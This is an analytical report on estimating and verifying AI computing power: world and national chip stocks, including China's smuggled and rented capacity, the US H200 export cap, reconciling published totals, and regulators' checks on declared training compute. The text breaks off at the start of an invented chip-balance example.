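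Estimates by user start with the AI developer. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies on data about power, spending and data-centre capacity. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, about three times the figure a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold over the same year, presumably because newer chips do more computing per watt.

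| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

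The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 30% of the world stock. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs products such as search and advertising. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies do not disclose how they divide their chips among research, products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

OpenAI leads this table but would barely appear in a ranking of owners. The roles of owner and user also overlap more than they used to. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Microsoft, its customer and the cloud company that owns the chip could each truthfully count the same chip in their capacity.

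In its ownership data, Epoch AI also counts chips at different stages for different owners. It counts most chips once a sale is recorded, as in its sales data, and the buyer at that point may be a server maker. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, it uses data-centre capacity that is already running. A chip still in a server factory is therefore counted if it is going to Microsoft but not if it is going to xAI.

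### What makes up China's total

China's computing power consists of legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The first three rows below overlap because the first row includes both H20s and Huawei's chips.

| Component | Estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, end of 2025 | About 1.2 million | |
| H20s, from 2024 to the April 2025 ban | 220,000 | |
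| Huawei's chips for 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000 to 620,000 |
| Smuggled chips, end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | Unknown | 670,000 to 9 million |

The 1.2 million figure is a rough calculation. Epoch AI states that nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling would equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so we multiplied 300,000 by four.

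Epoch AI identifies most of China's legal chip imports by model. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so Epoch counts every sale of those chips as a sale to a Chinese customer. This method will not work for the H200, which Nvidia has sold to both American and Chinese customers.

The 2026 forecasts for domestic chips are lower than the 2025 estimate. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or very roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, against 6.89 million B300-equivalents of "US production". Since TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, "US" must refer mainly to where the designers are headquartered.

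The components of the published totals also differ.

| Published figure | Legal imports | Domestic chips | Smuggled chips | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's "China" owner category | In | Huawei's in | Out | Out |
| The same, with smuggling switched on | In | Huawei's in | In | Out |
| Epoch AI's share based on customs records | In | In | In only if customs records show them | Out |
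| CNAS's production forecast | Out | In | Out | Out |

The description of the "China" category does not mention Cambricon. Cambricon's roughly 110,000 main chips from 2025 would add only about 29,000 H100e at the conversion rate given earlier.

China holds about 6% of the world stock of about 20 million H100e if smuggled chips are excluded, and 9% if they are included. An analyst who adds smuggled chips to China's total has to subtract them from another owner's, because Nvidia sold each chip only once. The share based on customs records, which covers chips since 2022, is about 10%.

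Counting rented capacity could greatly increase China's share. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower and an upper limit for this capacity, and its author knows of no cloud company that shares the true figure with the public or the US government. Adding the lower limit to China's own chips would raise its share to about 13%, and adding the upper limit would raise it to more than half. The upper limit is hard to believe, because it would mean that Chinese companies rent 9 million of the roughly 16 million H100e that the main US cloud companies own. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, calls for a scheme that would require providers to identify their customers.

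### Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with alleged diversions of chips from the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 such chips, or 282,000 H100e. The alleged Super Micro scheme and the Megaspeed case make up almost 90% of that computing power. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.

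Epoch AI reduces these figures to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate has the largest effect on the estimate. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100e into China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI uses 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the rate, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100e.

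The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2025, the estimate uses a range of 20 to 200 sellers, most of them selling between a few hundred and 12,000 chips a year. Adding the chips that buyers smuggle in without going through a seller gives a median of 700,000 chips.

The evidence on sellers is thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stock claims implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

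Epoch AI gives more weight to the first method, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the second. This happens because each method allows for a small chance of a very high total, and averaging random draws from two such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods draw on some of the same alleged deals, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

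Epoch AI compares its estimate of smuggled chips with one by ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria. Zakaria estimates 378,000 chips (452,000 H100e), and Epoch AI estimates 466,000 (663,000 H100e). Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs services can record the same legal shipment differently.

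### Partial lists and official totals

Another way to estimate national shares is to list large computing clusters and add them up by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced such a dataset, which is now part of Epoch AI's public data. CNAS used it to give shares of 74.4% for the US and 11.5% for all other countries except China, which leaves about 14% for China.

The dataset covers only part of the world stock, and its coverage varies by country. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. China's share could still be overstated, since the dataset also misses clusters elsewhere. Suppose one country has 800 chips, 100 of them in the dataset, and another has 100 chips, 25 of them in the dataset. The second country has 11% of the two countries' chips but 20% of those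 in the dataset. The 14% figure for China could therefore be too high or too low. It also dates from early 2025, and it assigns clusters to countries by location, so it doesn't show who uses them.

The gap between China and the United States appears wider when only their largest sites are compared. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's customs-based shares, China as a whole has about 14% as much capacity as the United States.

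China's government also publishes totals for national computing power, expressed in operations per second. To compare such a total with the estimates above, a reader has to know which number format it uses and whether it covers only AI chips or also ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. If a total of 100 exaFLOP/s (10²⁰ operations a second) covered only AI chips, it would equal about 51,000 H100s at 8 bits, 101,000 at 16 bits and 1.5 million at 32 bits. The 32-bit count is much higher because Nvidia rates the H100 at only 67 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

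### A cap based on US sales

In January 2026, the US government began to consider applications to export some advanced chips to China that it would previously have refused by default. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200. A chip must meet both limits, although a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations joins them with "or".

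The rule limits exports to China and Macau to half of US shipments, but it describes this limit in two ways. Its introduction compares shipments of the product to China and Macau with shipments for use in the United States, while the binding text compares the combined TPP of the chips. The two limits are the same for a single model, but they can differ if one licence application covers two models and officials add their TPP together. The text does not make clear whether officials would do this. Suppose US customers have received 100,000 of a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and 100,000 of one with a TPP of 8,000. Counting units of each product would allow exports of 50,000 of each. A combined TPP limit would allow 75,000 of the faster chip and none of the slower one.

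US shipments are those made to customers in the United States for use there, from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. An H200 that Microsoft installs in Europe therefore doesn't raise the cap, even though an American company owns it. Exporters have to supply the figures, which outsiders have to estimate. CNAS assumes that Nvidia has sold 2 million H200s and that 85% went to US customers, which gives a cap of 850,000.

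| What the 50% applies to | Chips | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of H200s since launch | 1.7 million | 850,000 |
| 75% of H200s since launch | 1.5 million | 750,000 |
| All H200s sold worldwide | 2 million | 1 million |
| 85% of Hopper chips sold outside China, January to October 2025 | 595,000 | About 300,000 |

Only the first two rows follow the rule, and they differ because they assume different US shares. The 85% comes from the supercomputer dataset with China excluded. The exact figure is 74.4 divided by 85.9, or nearly 87%, and using it would add about 16,000 chips to the cap. The 75% is an estimate of the US share of the world's AI computing power from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. It is a poor choice here because the world total includes China, while the 2 million H200s were sales to other countries.

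As the last row shows, a cap based only on 2025 sales would be about a third as large, because American buyers had largely moved on to Blackwell by then. It would be smaller still without the H100s in the Hopper figure. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* describes the cap as based on the previous year's US sales, but its figure of about 890,000 chips matches CNAS's total since launch for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, measured in H200-equivalents. CNAS calculates that the cap would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government allowed exports of every eligible model.

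The cap is also cumulative across all exports of a model to date, so China could not buy another 850,000 H200s each year. It rises by one chip for every two that US customers buy, so it will barely grow for an old model. CNAS also describes the rule as a statement of policy that the government could change or exceed.

Other parts of the rule define a Chinese customer differently. Licence applications for a Chinese company's data centre outside China still face a presumption of refusal because of where the company is headquartered. Exporters also have to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent company is headquartered in one of them. The same company could therefore fall under different provisions depending on where it puts the chips and how it uses them.

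### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

Permission to export a chip does not add it to China's stock. In May 2026, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that approved companies could buy "up to 75,000 chips" but that Nvidia had not delivered any. The wording doesn't make clear whether 75,000 is the limit for each company or for all ten. If it is for each, the total is 750,000, which fits better with records that a US House committee released in November 2026, showing approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

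H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). They then increased, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

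| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Approved for export, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 |
| In Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Sold, quarter ending 25 October 2026 | About 94,000 |
| In the hands of several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

The 94,000 figure is based on the assumption that all the revenue came from H200s at $25,600 each, the middle price for a Hopper chip in 2025. Adding these rows together could count the same chip more than once. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are the hardest to classify because they have left the United States, but companies on the mainland cannot use them yet. Including them would raise the estimate of China's own stock at the end of 2025 by about a third.

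Data centres go through similar stages. A company may announce a site, sign contracts for power and chips, and open it years later or not at all. The Federal Reserve staff show planned clusters separately from existing ones, but their total for 2030 includes undated projects of up to 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second, about as much as 100,000 H100s. They leave China out of the planned figures because there is too little information, so the chart cannot show whether China is catching up.

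A CNAS chart compares the export cap, which is the most the rule would permit, with a forecast of Chinese production, the announced capacity of the world's largest data centre, and an estimate of the chips OpenAI has in use. CNAS concluded that the cap of nearly 900,000 H200s was close to OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for OpenAI is about twice that.

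## Reconciling and publishing totals

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia chips then in operation had as much computing power as about 4 million H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The first figure covers only Nvidia and subtracts chips that have failed, while the second covers five makers and counts every chip they have sold. The two figures therefore do not show that the world's AI computing power almost quadrupled in eleven months.

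An analyst who uses only the newer of two totals can't tell how much of the increase is real. Accountants reconcile two totals with a bridge, a list that starts with one total and shows how much each reason for the difference adds or subtracts to reach the other.

### From 4 million to 15 million

The bridge below is in millions of H100e and uses Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates as they stood on 28 January 2026. It treats the February figure as a count for the end of 2024 and the January figure as a count for the end of September 2025.

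| Line | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in operation (published February 2025) | | 4.0 |
| Failed and retired chips | Unknown | |
| Chips sold but not yet running | Unknown | |
| Chips sold before 2022, which the January data omit | Unknown | |
| Changes to the estimates of Nvidia's sales | Unknown | |
| The four unknown lines together | +0.69 | 4.69 |
| Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at the end of 2024 | +2.19 | 6.88 |
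| Sales by all five makers, January to September 2025 | +9.66 | 16.54 |
| Increase in the TPU estimate after the January release | −0.74 | 15.80 |
| World total (published January 2026) | | More than 15 |

The data determine only the sum of the four unknown lines, and that sum depends on which date the February figure describes. If it describes the end of September 2024, when Nvidia's cumulative sales were 3.45 million H100e, the sum is −0.55 million instead of +0.69 million.

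The unknown lines probably also have opposing effects on the total. If chips take three months to go into operation, only those sold by the end of September were running at the end of 2024. Those chips total 3.45 million H100e, which is below 4 million even before subtracting failures. Either Epoch AI's earlier estimate of Nvidia's sales was higher than its current one, or the February figure included chips from before 2022.

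Epoch AI has changed how it calculates H100-equivalents. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) based them on 16-bit speed, while the 2026 data use 8-bit speed. The change doesn't need a line here because it hardly affects Nvidia's main AI chips, though it could matter for a total that included Google's older TPUs.

The January release has no as-of date, so the end-of-September date is inferred. On 29 January, Epoch AI recorded a 36% increase in its estimate of TPU computing power. Removing that increase from the later data gives 15.8 million H100e for the end of September, which fits "more than 15 million". Including the unfinished last quarter of 2025 would give 17.3 million, which Epoch AI would probably have rounded to a higher number.

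The order of the lines also affects their size. The bridge adds the other four makers at the end of 2024, when they had sold 2.19 million H100e. Adding them at the end of September 2025 would give the same total, but their line would be 5.88 million and the growth line would shrink to 5.97 million, which is Nvidia's growth alone. Adding them first makes sense for measuring growth in the world stock, because the growth line then covers all five makers.

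On that basis, the stock grew 2.4-fold in nine months, a pace of about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing 15 million by 4 million and using the publication dates would give about 4.2-fold a year.

### The newest world totals

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives a total of 17.1 million H100e for early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The article also calls this "17.1 million GPUs", which is a different quantity. In Epoch AI's January data, 18.1 million H100e correspond to about 20.7 million chips, because slow chips outnumber fast ones.

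Stanford's total probably differs from the figure of about 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 mostly because the two cover different dates. Stanford probably used Epoch AI's January data, since its growth rate and Nvidia's share match those data. They stop on 26 October 2025 for Nvidia and on 2 November for Google. Extending both makers' sales to the end of the year at the same daily rate, and assuming AMD's fourth quarter matched its third, adds about 2.6 million H100e to the 18.1 million. The later cut to the Trainium2 estimate removes 0.7 million, which leaves 19.9 million.

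Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the total 8-bit speed of all chips sold to date had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the January data's figure of 12.6 million H100e for mid-2025 by 2.6 gives about 33 million for mid-2026, though this combines two editions of the data. Applying the Trainium2 cut to the mid-2025 figure would lower the result to roughly 32 million.

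Epoch AI also measured the same chips by their capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that work through long tasks, and found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold. The measure is an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored text, so it depends on memory and the links between chips as well as speed. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 equals eight H200s, compared with about 2.5 in H100e, and Blackwell chips provide 73% of the world's capacity instead of 50%. These figures are theoretical. When Epoch AI checked the measure against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted output.

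### How errors add up

Each part of a world total is an estimate with its own margin of error. The margin on the sum depends on whether the parts are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose an analyst estimates that one company has 300,000 chips, give or take 60,000, and another has 400,000, give or take 80,000. Both margins are 20%. If the errors are independent, the margin on the total is the square root of the sum of the squares:

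√(60,000² + 80,000²) = 100,000

The total is 700,000 chips, give or take 100,000 (about 14%). The percentage error falls when the two estimates are added because one will sometimes be too high when the other is too low.

Now suppose the analyst made both estimates by dividing the companies' spending, $7.5 billion and $10 billion, by the same assumed price of $25,000 a chip. If the chips actually cost $31,250, the companies have 240,000 and 320,000. The first estimate is 60,000 too high and the second is 80,000 too high, so the estimated total of 700,000 is too high by 140,000, the full 20%. Adding more companies would not reduce this error. With ten companies of equal size, independent errors would bring the margin down to about 6%, but an error in the shared price would leave it at 20%.

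A wrong price distorts a comparison less. The second company has 57% of the two companies' chips at either price. Errors can also offset each other when an analyst knows a maker's total revenue but has to guess how it splits between two products, because overestimating one means underestimating the other. This is probably one reason Epoch AI's combined count of Hopper and Blackwell chips was closer to Nvidia's own figures than its count of either generation was.

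The range around an annual total depends on whether the quarterly errors are treated as independent or shared. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the H100 and H200 in 2024 add up to 2.67 million chips. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is about 2.47 to 2.91 million. If they are fully shared, the four low ends and the four high ends can simply be added up, which gives 2.28 to 3.14 million. The wider range is probably closer to the truth, because Epoch AI applies the same price range, $25,000 to $32,000, to all four quarters.

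Sometimes a total depends almost entirely on one assumption. ChinaTalk has published two estimates of the computing power available to China. The first, about 2.7 million H100e, adds up chips and rented capacity. The second, about 2.8 million, is based on the workload of Chinese AI services. The two analysts did not share their numbers until they had finished, so the match looks impressive.

However, the second estimate divides a minimum need of 558,000 H100e by the share of the whole fleet in use at any moment, which is assumed to be 20%. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give results from 5.6 million H100e down to 1.9 million. It says each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over the whole range, and near 20% the change is about 140,000. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that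 happen to match.

### Revisions and growth rates

When a publisher improves its method, it has to recalculate earlier years so that growth rates can be calculated from consistent data. Suppose a maker's chips amount to 1 million H100e at the end of one year and 2 million at the end of the next, and a better method raises both figures by 36%, to 1.36 million and 2.72 million. The stock doubled under either method, but someone who compares the old first-year figure with the new second-year figure will conclude that it grew 2.72-fold.

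When Epoch AI revised its TPU figures, it changed its estimates of when Google moved from one chip to the next, so some quarters rose more than others. For example, it assumed a later start for the v6e, in the third quarter of 2024, but made it Google's main chip by early 2025. Multiplying all the old figures by 1.36 would miss these differences, so Epoch AI had to rerun the model for every quarter to get a consistent series.

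Epoch AI's addition of chipmakers in 2024 distorts the measured growth of the stock as well as sales. In the January data, the stock grew 4.4-fold during 2024, or 3.6-fold for Nvidia and Google alone. Epoch AI avoided part of this problem in its chip ownership analysis by starting the trend in 2024. It also left out the first quarter of 2026 because the figures were not final.

Readers also need to know whether a growth rate describes the stock or the chips added to it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. The January page is less clear, because it describes "total available computing capacity" as growing 3.3-fold a year, but that rate comes from a fit to quarterly sales.

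### What to state with a total

A publisher can prevent most of these mistakes by giving seven pieces of information with each total.

| What to state | Fault it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Confusing chips with H100e | The "17.1 million GPUs" in Business Today |
| Inclusion rule | Growth that comes from adding makers | Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which enter Epoch AI's data in 2024 |
| Stage | Comparing chips sold with chips in operation | Epoch AI's totals of February 2025 and January 2026 |
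| As-of date | Using the publication date as the date of the stock | The January total, which probably describes September |
| Range, with any shared assumptions | Treating related errors as independent | One price range for all H100s and H200s sold in 2024 |
| Overlap between categories | Counting chips twice | Oracle's chips, which were also under "Other" until April 2026 |
| Change log | Mistaking a correction for growth | The 36% increase in TPU computing power |

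Epoch AI provides most of this, though often on a separate documentation page. For its estimates of the chips that AI developers use, it also publishes every intermediate quantity, so a reader who doubts one assumption can replace it and recalculate the total.

Without this information, a reader may see that a total is wrong but not why. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, reports that ten countries have 496 large AI clusters with the computing power of 79 million H100s, and attributes the data to Epoch AI. But 79 million is about four times what the main chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, and more than twice the estimate for mid-2026. Existing clusters can't contain more chips than the makers have sold, so the total may include planned sites, but the article gives neither a stage nor an as-of date.

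### Itemised compute reports

Casper and colleagues want similar disclosure for training compute. They propose that developers produce an itemised, auditable report, justifying each estimate and each activity they leave out. They compare this to the records companies send to financial regulators. A regulator could use the reports to find errors and see how developers' spending is changing, and developers would have a reason to keep better records.

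An itemised report would also make disagreements about what to count less damaging. Applying different counting rules to the earlier ledger gave three different totals for the same model. A regulator with only one of those totals could not work out the others, but with the ledger it could apply any of the rules and recalculate old totals if the law changed.

Casper and colleagues also criticise the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines for letting the method of calculation vary with context. They suggest separate thresholds for cost and compute as a further check. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to generate them, but it has a record of what it paid. Data written by people can be expensive but take no compute.

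Such detailed records may be burdensome to keep, an objection Microsoft raised to tracking synthetic data. Erben and colleagues' exemption for minor items addresses the same concern. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, and suggest that regulators publish templates and acceptable margins of error. These measures should limit the burden for work on a developer's own chips, since the developer already has to schedule each job. They would help less with exploratory research that contributes to several models.

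Secrecy is probably the harder problem. A published breakdown would show competitors how much compute a company uses for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed experiments, which reveals more about its methods than a single total. Secrecy is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method. Casper and colleagues don't specify who would see the reports, and they concede that putting their principles into practice may require compromises. Companies could give the regulator the breakdown in confidence and publish only the total and the counting rule.

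Developers have to report much less today. Under the EU rules, the company in the ledger would report a single figure, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how it estimated this, but would not have to list the compute used for each activity. California's SB 53 doesn't require a breakdown either. Companies that have to notify the Commission should already have some of the material for an itemised report, because the Commission expects them to document their estimates.

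## Checking declared totals

Companies supply most of the figures that regulators use, so someone has to check whether a declared training run was as large as the developer stated, whether the developer left out any runs, and whether a company or country left out any chips. Each needs its own check because a developer could report one run accurately and omit another, and a complete list of a company's chips doesn't show what the chips were used for.

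### The size of a declared run

The easiest check is to estimate the same run in more than one way. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare a developer's hardware estimate with its architecture estimate. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation and regard a twofold gap as normal. The tenfold threshold seems too lenient, because two estimates that differ by a factor of more than about 1.86 cannot both fall within the Commission's 30% margin. A regulator could reasonably question the developer long before the gap reaches tenfold.

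Erben and colleagues concede that this comparison would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. Electricity use can provide a third estimate, since the AI Act requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all on H100s, and reports that training used 12 gigawatt-hours. An H100 draws about 1,400 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At 50% utilisation, 12 gigawatt-hours is enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is almost twice the declared amount and above the EU threshold. But a utilisation of 26%, which is within the usual range, would also explain the gap, so the regulator would need the measured utilisation before drawing any conclusion.

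Cloud companies keep their own billing and maintenance records of which chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and each chip's peak speed gives an upper limit on the size of a run. The real run may be much smaller, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. Erben and colleagues see few technical obstacles to using these records but several legal ones. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments, or it could encourage developers to submit the records voluntarily. The records are less independent if the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as with Google.

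A regulator can also estimate the compute that would normally produce a model's test results. The estimate is imprecise because small differences in performance correspond to large differences in compute. If prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, as in the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a model with 10% less error than expected appears to have used twice the compute. The same improvement could come from better data or from learning from a larger teacher model, whose training the Commission leaves out of the total. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks with this method on models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. An unusually good result would be a reason to request documents, but not evidence of a false report.

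### Estimating operations from power use

All these checks rely on records or test results. A verifier could instead measure a run as it happens, ideally without seeing the developer's code or data. One researcher tried this on a machine with two Nvidia V100s, an older chip that developers once used to train leading models.

The estimator received data on how much power the chips drew, how busy their memory was, and how much data passed between them. The researcher wrote 91 small training jobs with different model sizes, text lengths and other settings, then dropped three that did not keep the chips busy enough to resemble a serious training run. Each of the other 88 ran ten times. Separate software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices in each job.

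The basic version estimated the number of operations in a job by subtracting the energy for idling, moving data and other overheads from the job's total energy use, then dividing the rest by the energy needed for one operation. The researcher set these energy values using two-thirds of the jobs and tested them on the remaining third, repeating the process with 200 random splits.

| Version of the estimator | Median error |
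|---|---|
| Formula using all three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula using power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

The formula worked better with power alone than with all three signals, and a power meter is also easier to install than equipment that monitors the traffic between chips. Deliberate attempts to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%, and in the worst case it missed 41% of the operations.

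The median error of 10.4% is well below the Commission's 30% margin, but half the errors were larger than 10.4%. The test jobs also differed from a real training run, since they used random data and only 16-bit numbers. The energy per operation depends on the chip and the number format, so a verifier would have to recalibrate the estimator for each combination. Across the thousands of chips in a large run, a calibration error would not average out because it would push every chip's estimate in the same direction. The power readings also came from the chips' own sensors, while a verifier who did not trust the developer would want an independent meter.

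### Counters on the chip

A counter built into each chip could record operations directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, not to resist tampering. The second would scatter about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 0.5% to a chip that has 80 billion. The third would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari rates on-chip counting as still needing research because no working prototype exists.

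Adding up the counts from many chips is difficult because the chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 50 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 150 and A would add this to its 100, making 250, even though the two chips performed only 150 operations.

*Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by giving each chip a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data. A's list would show 100 for A and 50 for B. When B sends back the entry for A's 100 operations, A already has it and adds nothing. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training. The list also has to cover computation done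 elsewhere, such as the earlier training of a half-finished model that a developer loads from storage. Petrie and Aarne propose logging a digital fingerprint of all incoming data so that an auditor could later confirm where it came from.

A perfect counter would record every operation that could have influenced the result, including recomputed activations, which the Commission lets developers leave out. Its count would therefore not match the legal total, and a regulator would need an agreed way to convert one to the other.

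Counters also won't be useful for several years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would take one to four years to add them to their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

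### Training or inference

A count of operations is not enough to apply a training threshold, because the same chips also run finished models. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that declares 80% of a data centre's work as inference and 20% as training, when all of it is a single training run. If the site runs 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, they perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The declared 20% is 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the thresholds in California and New York, but the actual run is more than three times either threshold.

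Software can recognise training from patterns in power use, memory activity and network traffic. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when nobody was trying to hide it. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were large training runs, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would find nine or ten of them and also flag about 50 other jobs.

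Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. Generating attempts for a model to learn from looks the same as answering users, but the Commission's general rule counts it as training compute, and it can take up most of a reinforcement-learning stage. A classifier that labelled this work as inference would put it in the wrong legal category, even though the chips were running inference.

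One way to check a declared total is to test whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes checking random samples of the data passing between chips, along with readings from power sensors outside the chips. If the declared work ran unusually slowly, or the chips used more power than it required, they may also have been doing undeclared work.

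### Undeclared runs

To find undeclared runs, a regulator can start by identifying who has enough chips for one. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They also suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, reports of large chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s.

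The usefulness of such a map depends on the size of the smallest cluster it includes. Before its revocation, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. That cutoff would be much too high for enforcing the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 1,600 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach in six months.

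A map shows which companies could have trained a large model, but not which ones did. To establish a breach of EU law, the regulator would also have to show that the company put such a model on the EU market without the required notice. A company with a large cluster and a surprisingly capable model is an obvious one to ask about.

Employees may know about a run that leaves no other trace, such as one in a known cluster that is thought to be serving users. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is enough, and suggest anonymous reporting channels and guarantees of confidentiality. But a regulator can't rely on anyone coming forward, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that there are no undeclared runs.

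### The chip balance

To check whether any chips are missing, a verifier can compare a declared stock with the stock that other records imply:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = closing stock

All the figures must use the same unit and counting rule, and the flows must cover exactly the period between the two stock dates. In this invented example, a country declares its year-end stock, and inspectors calculate what that stock should be.

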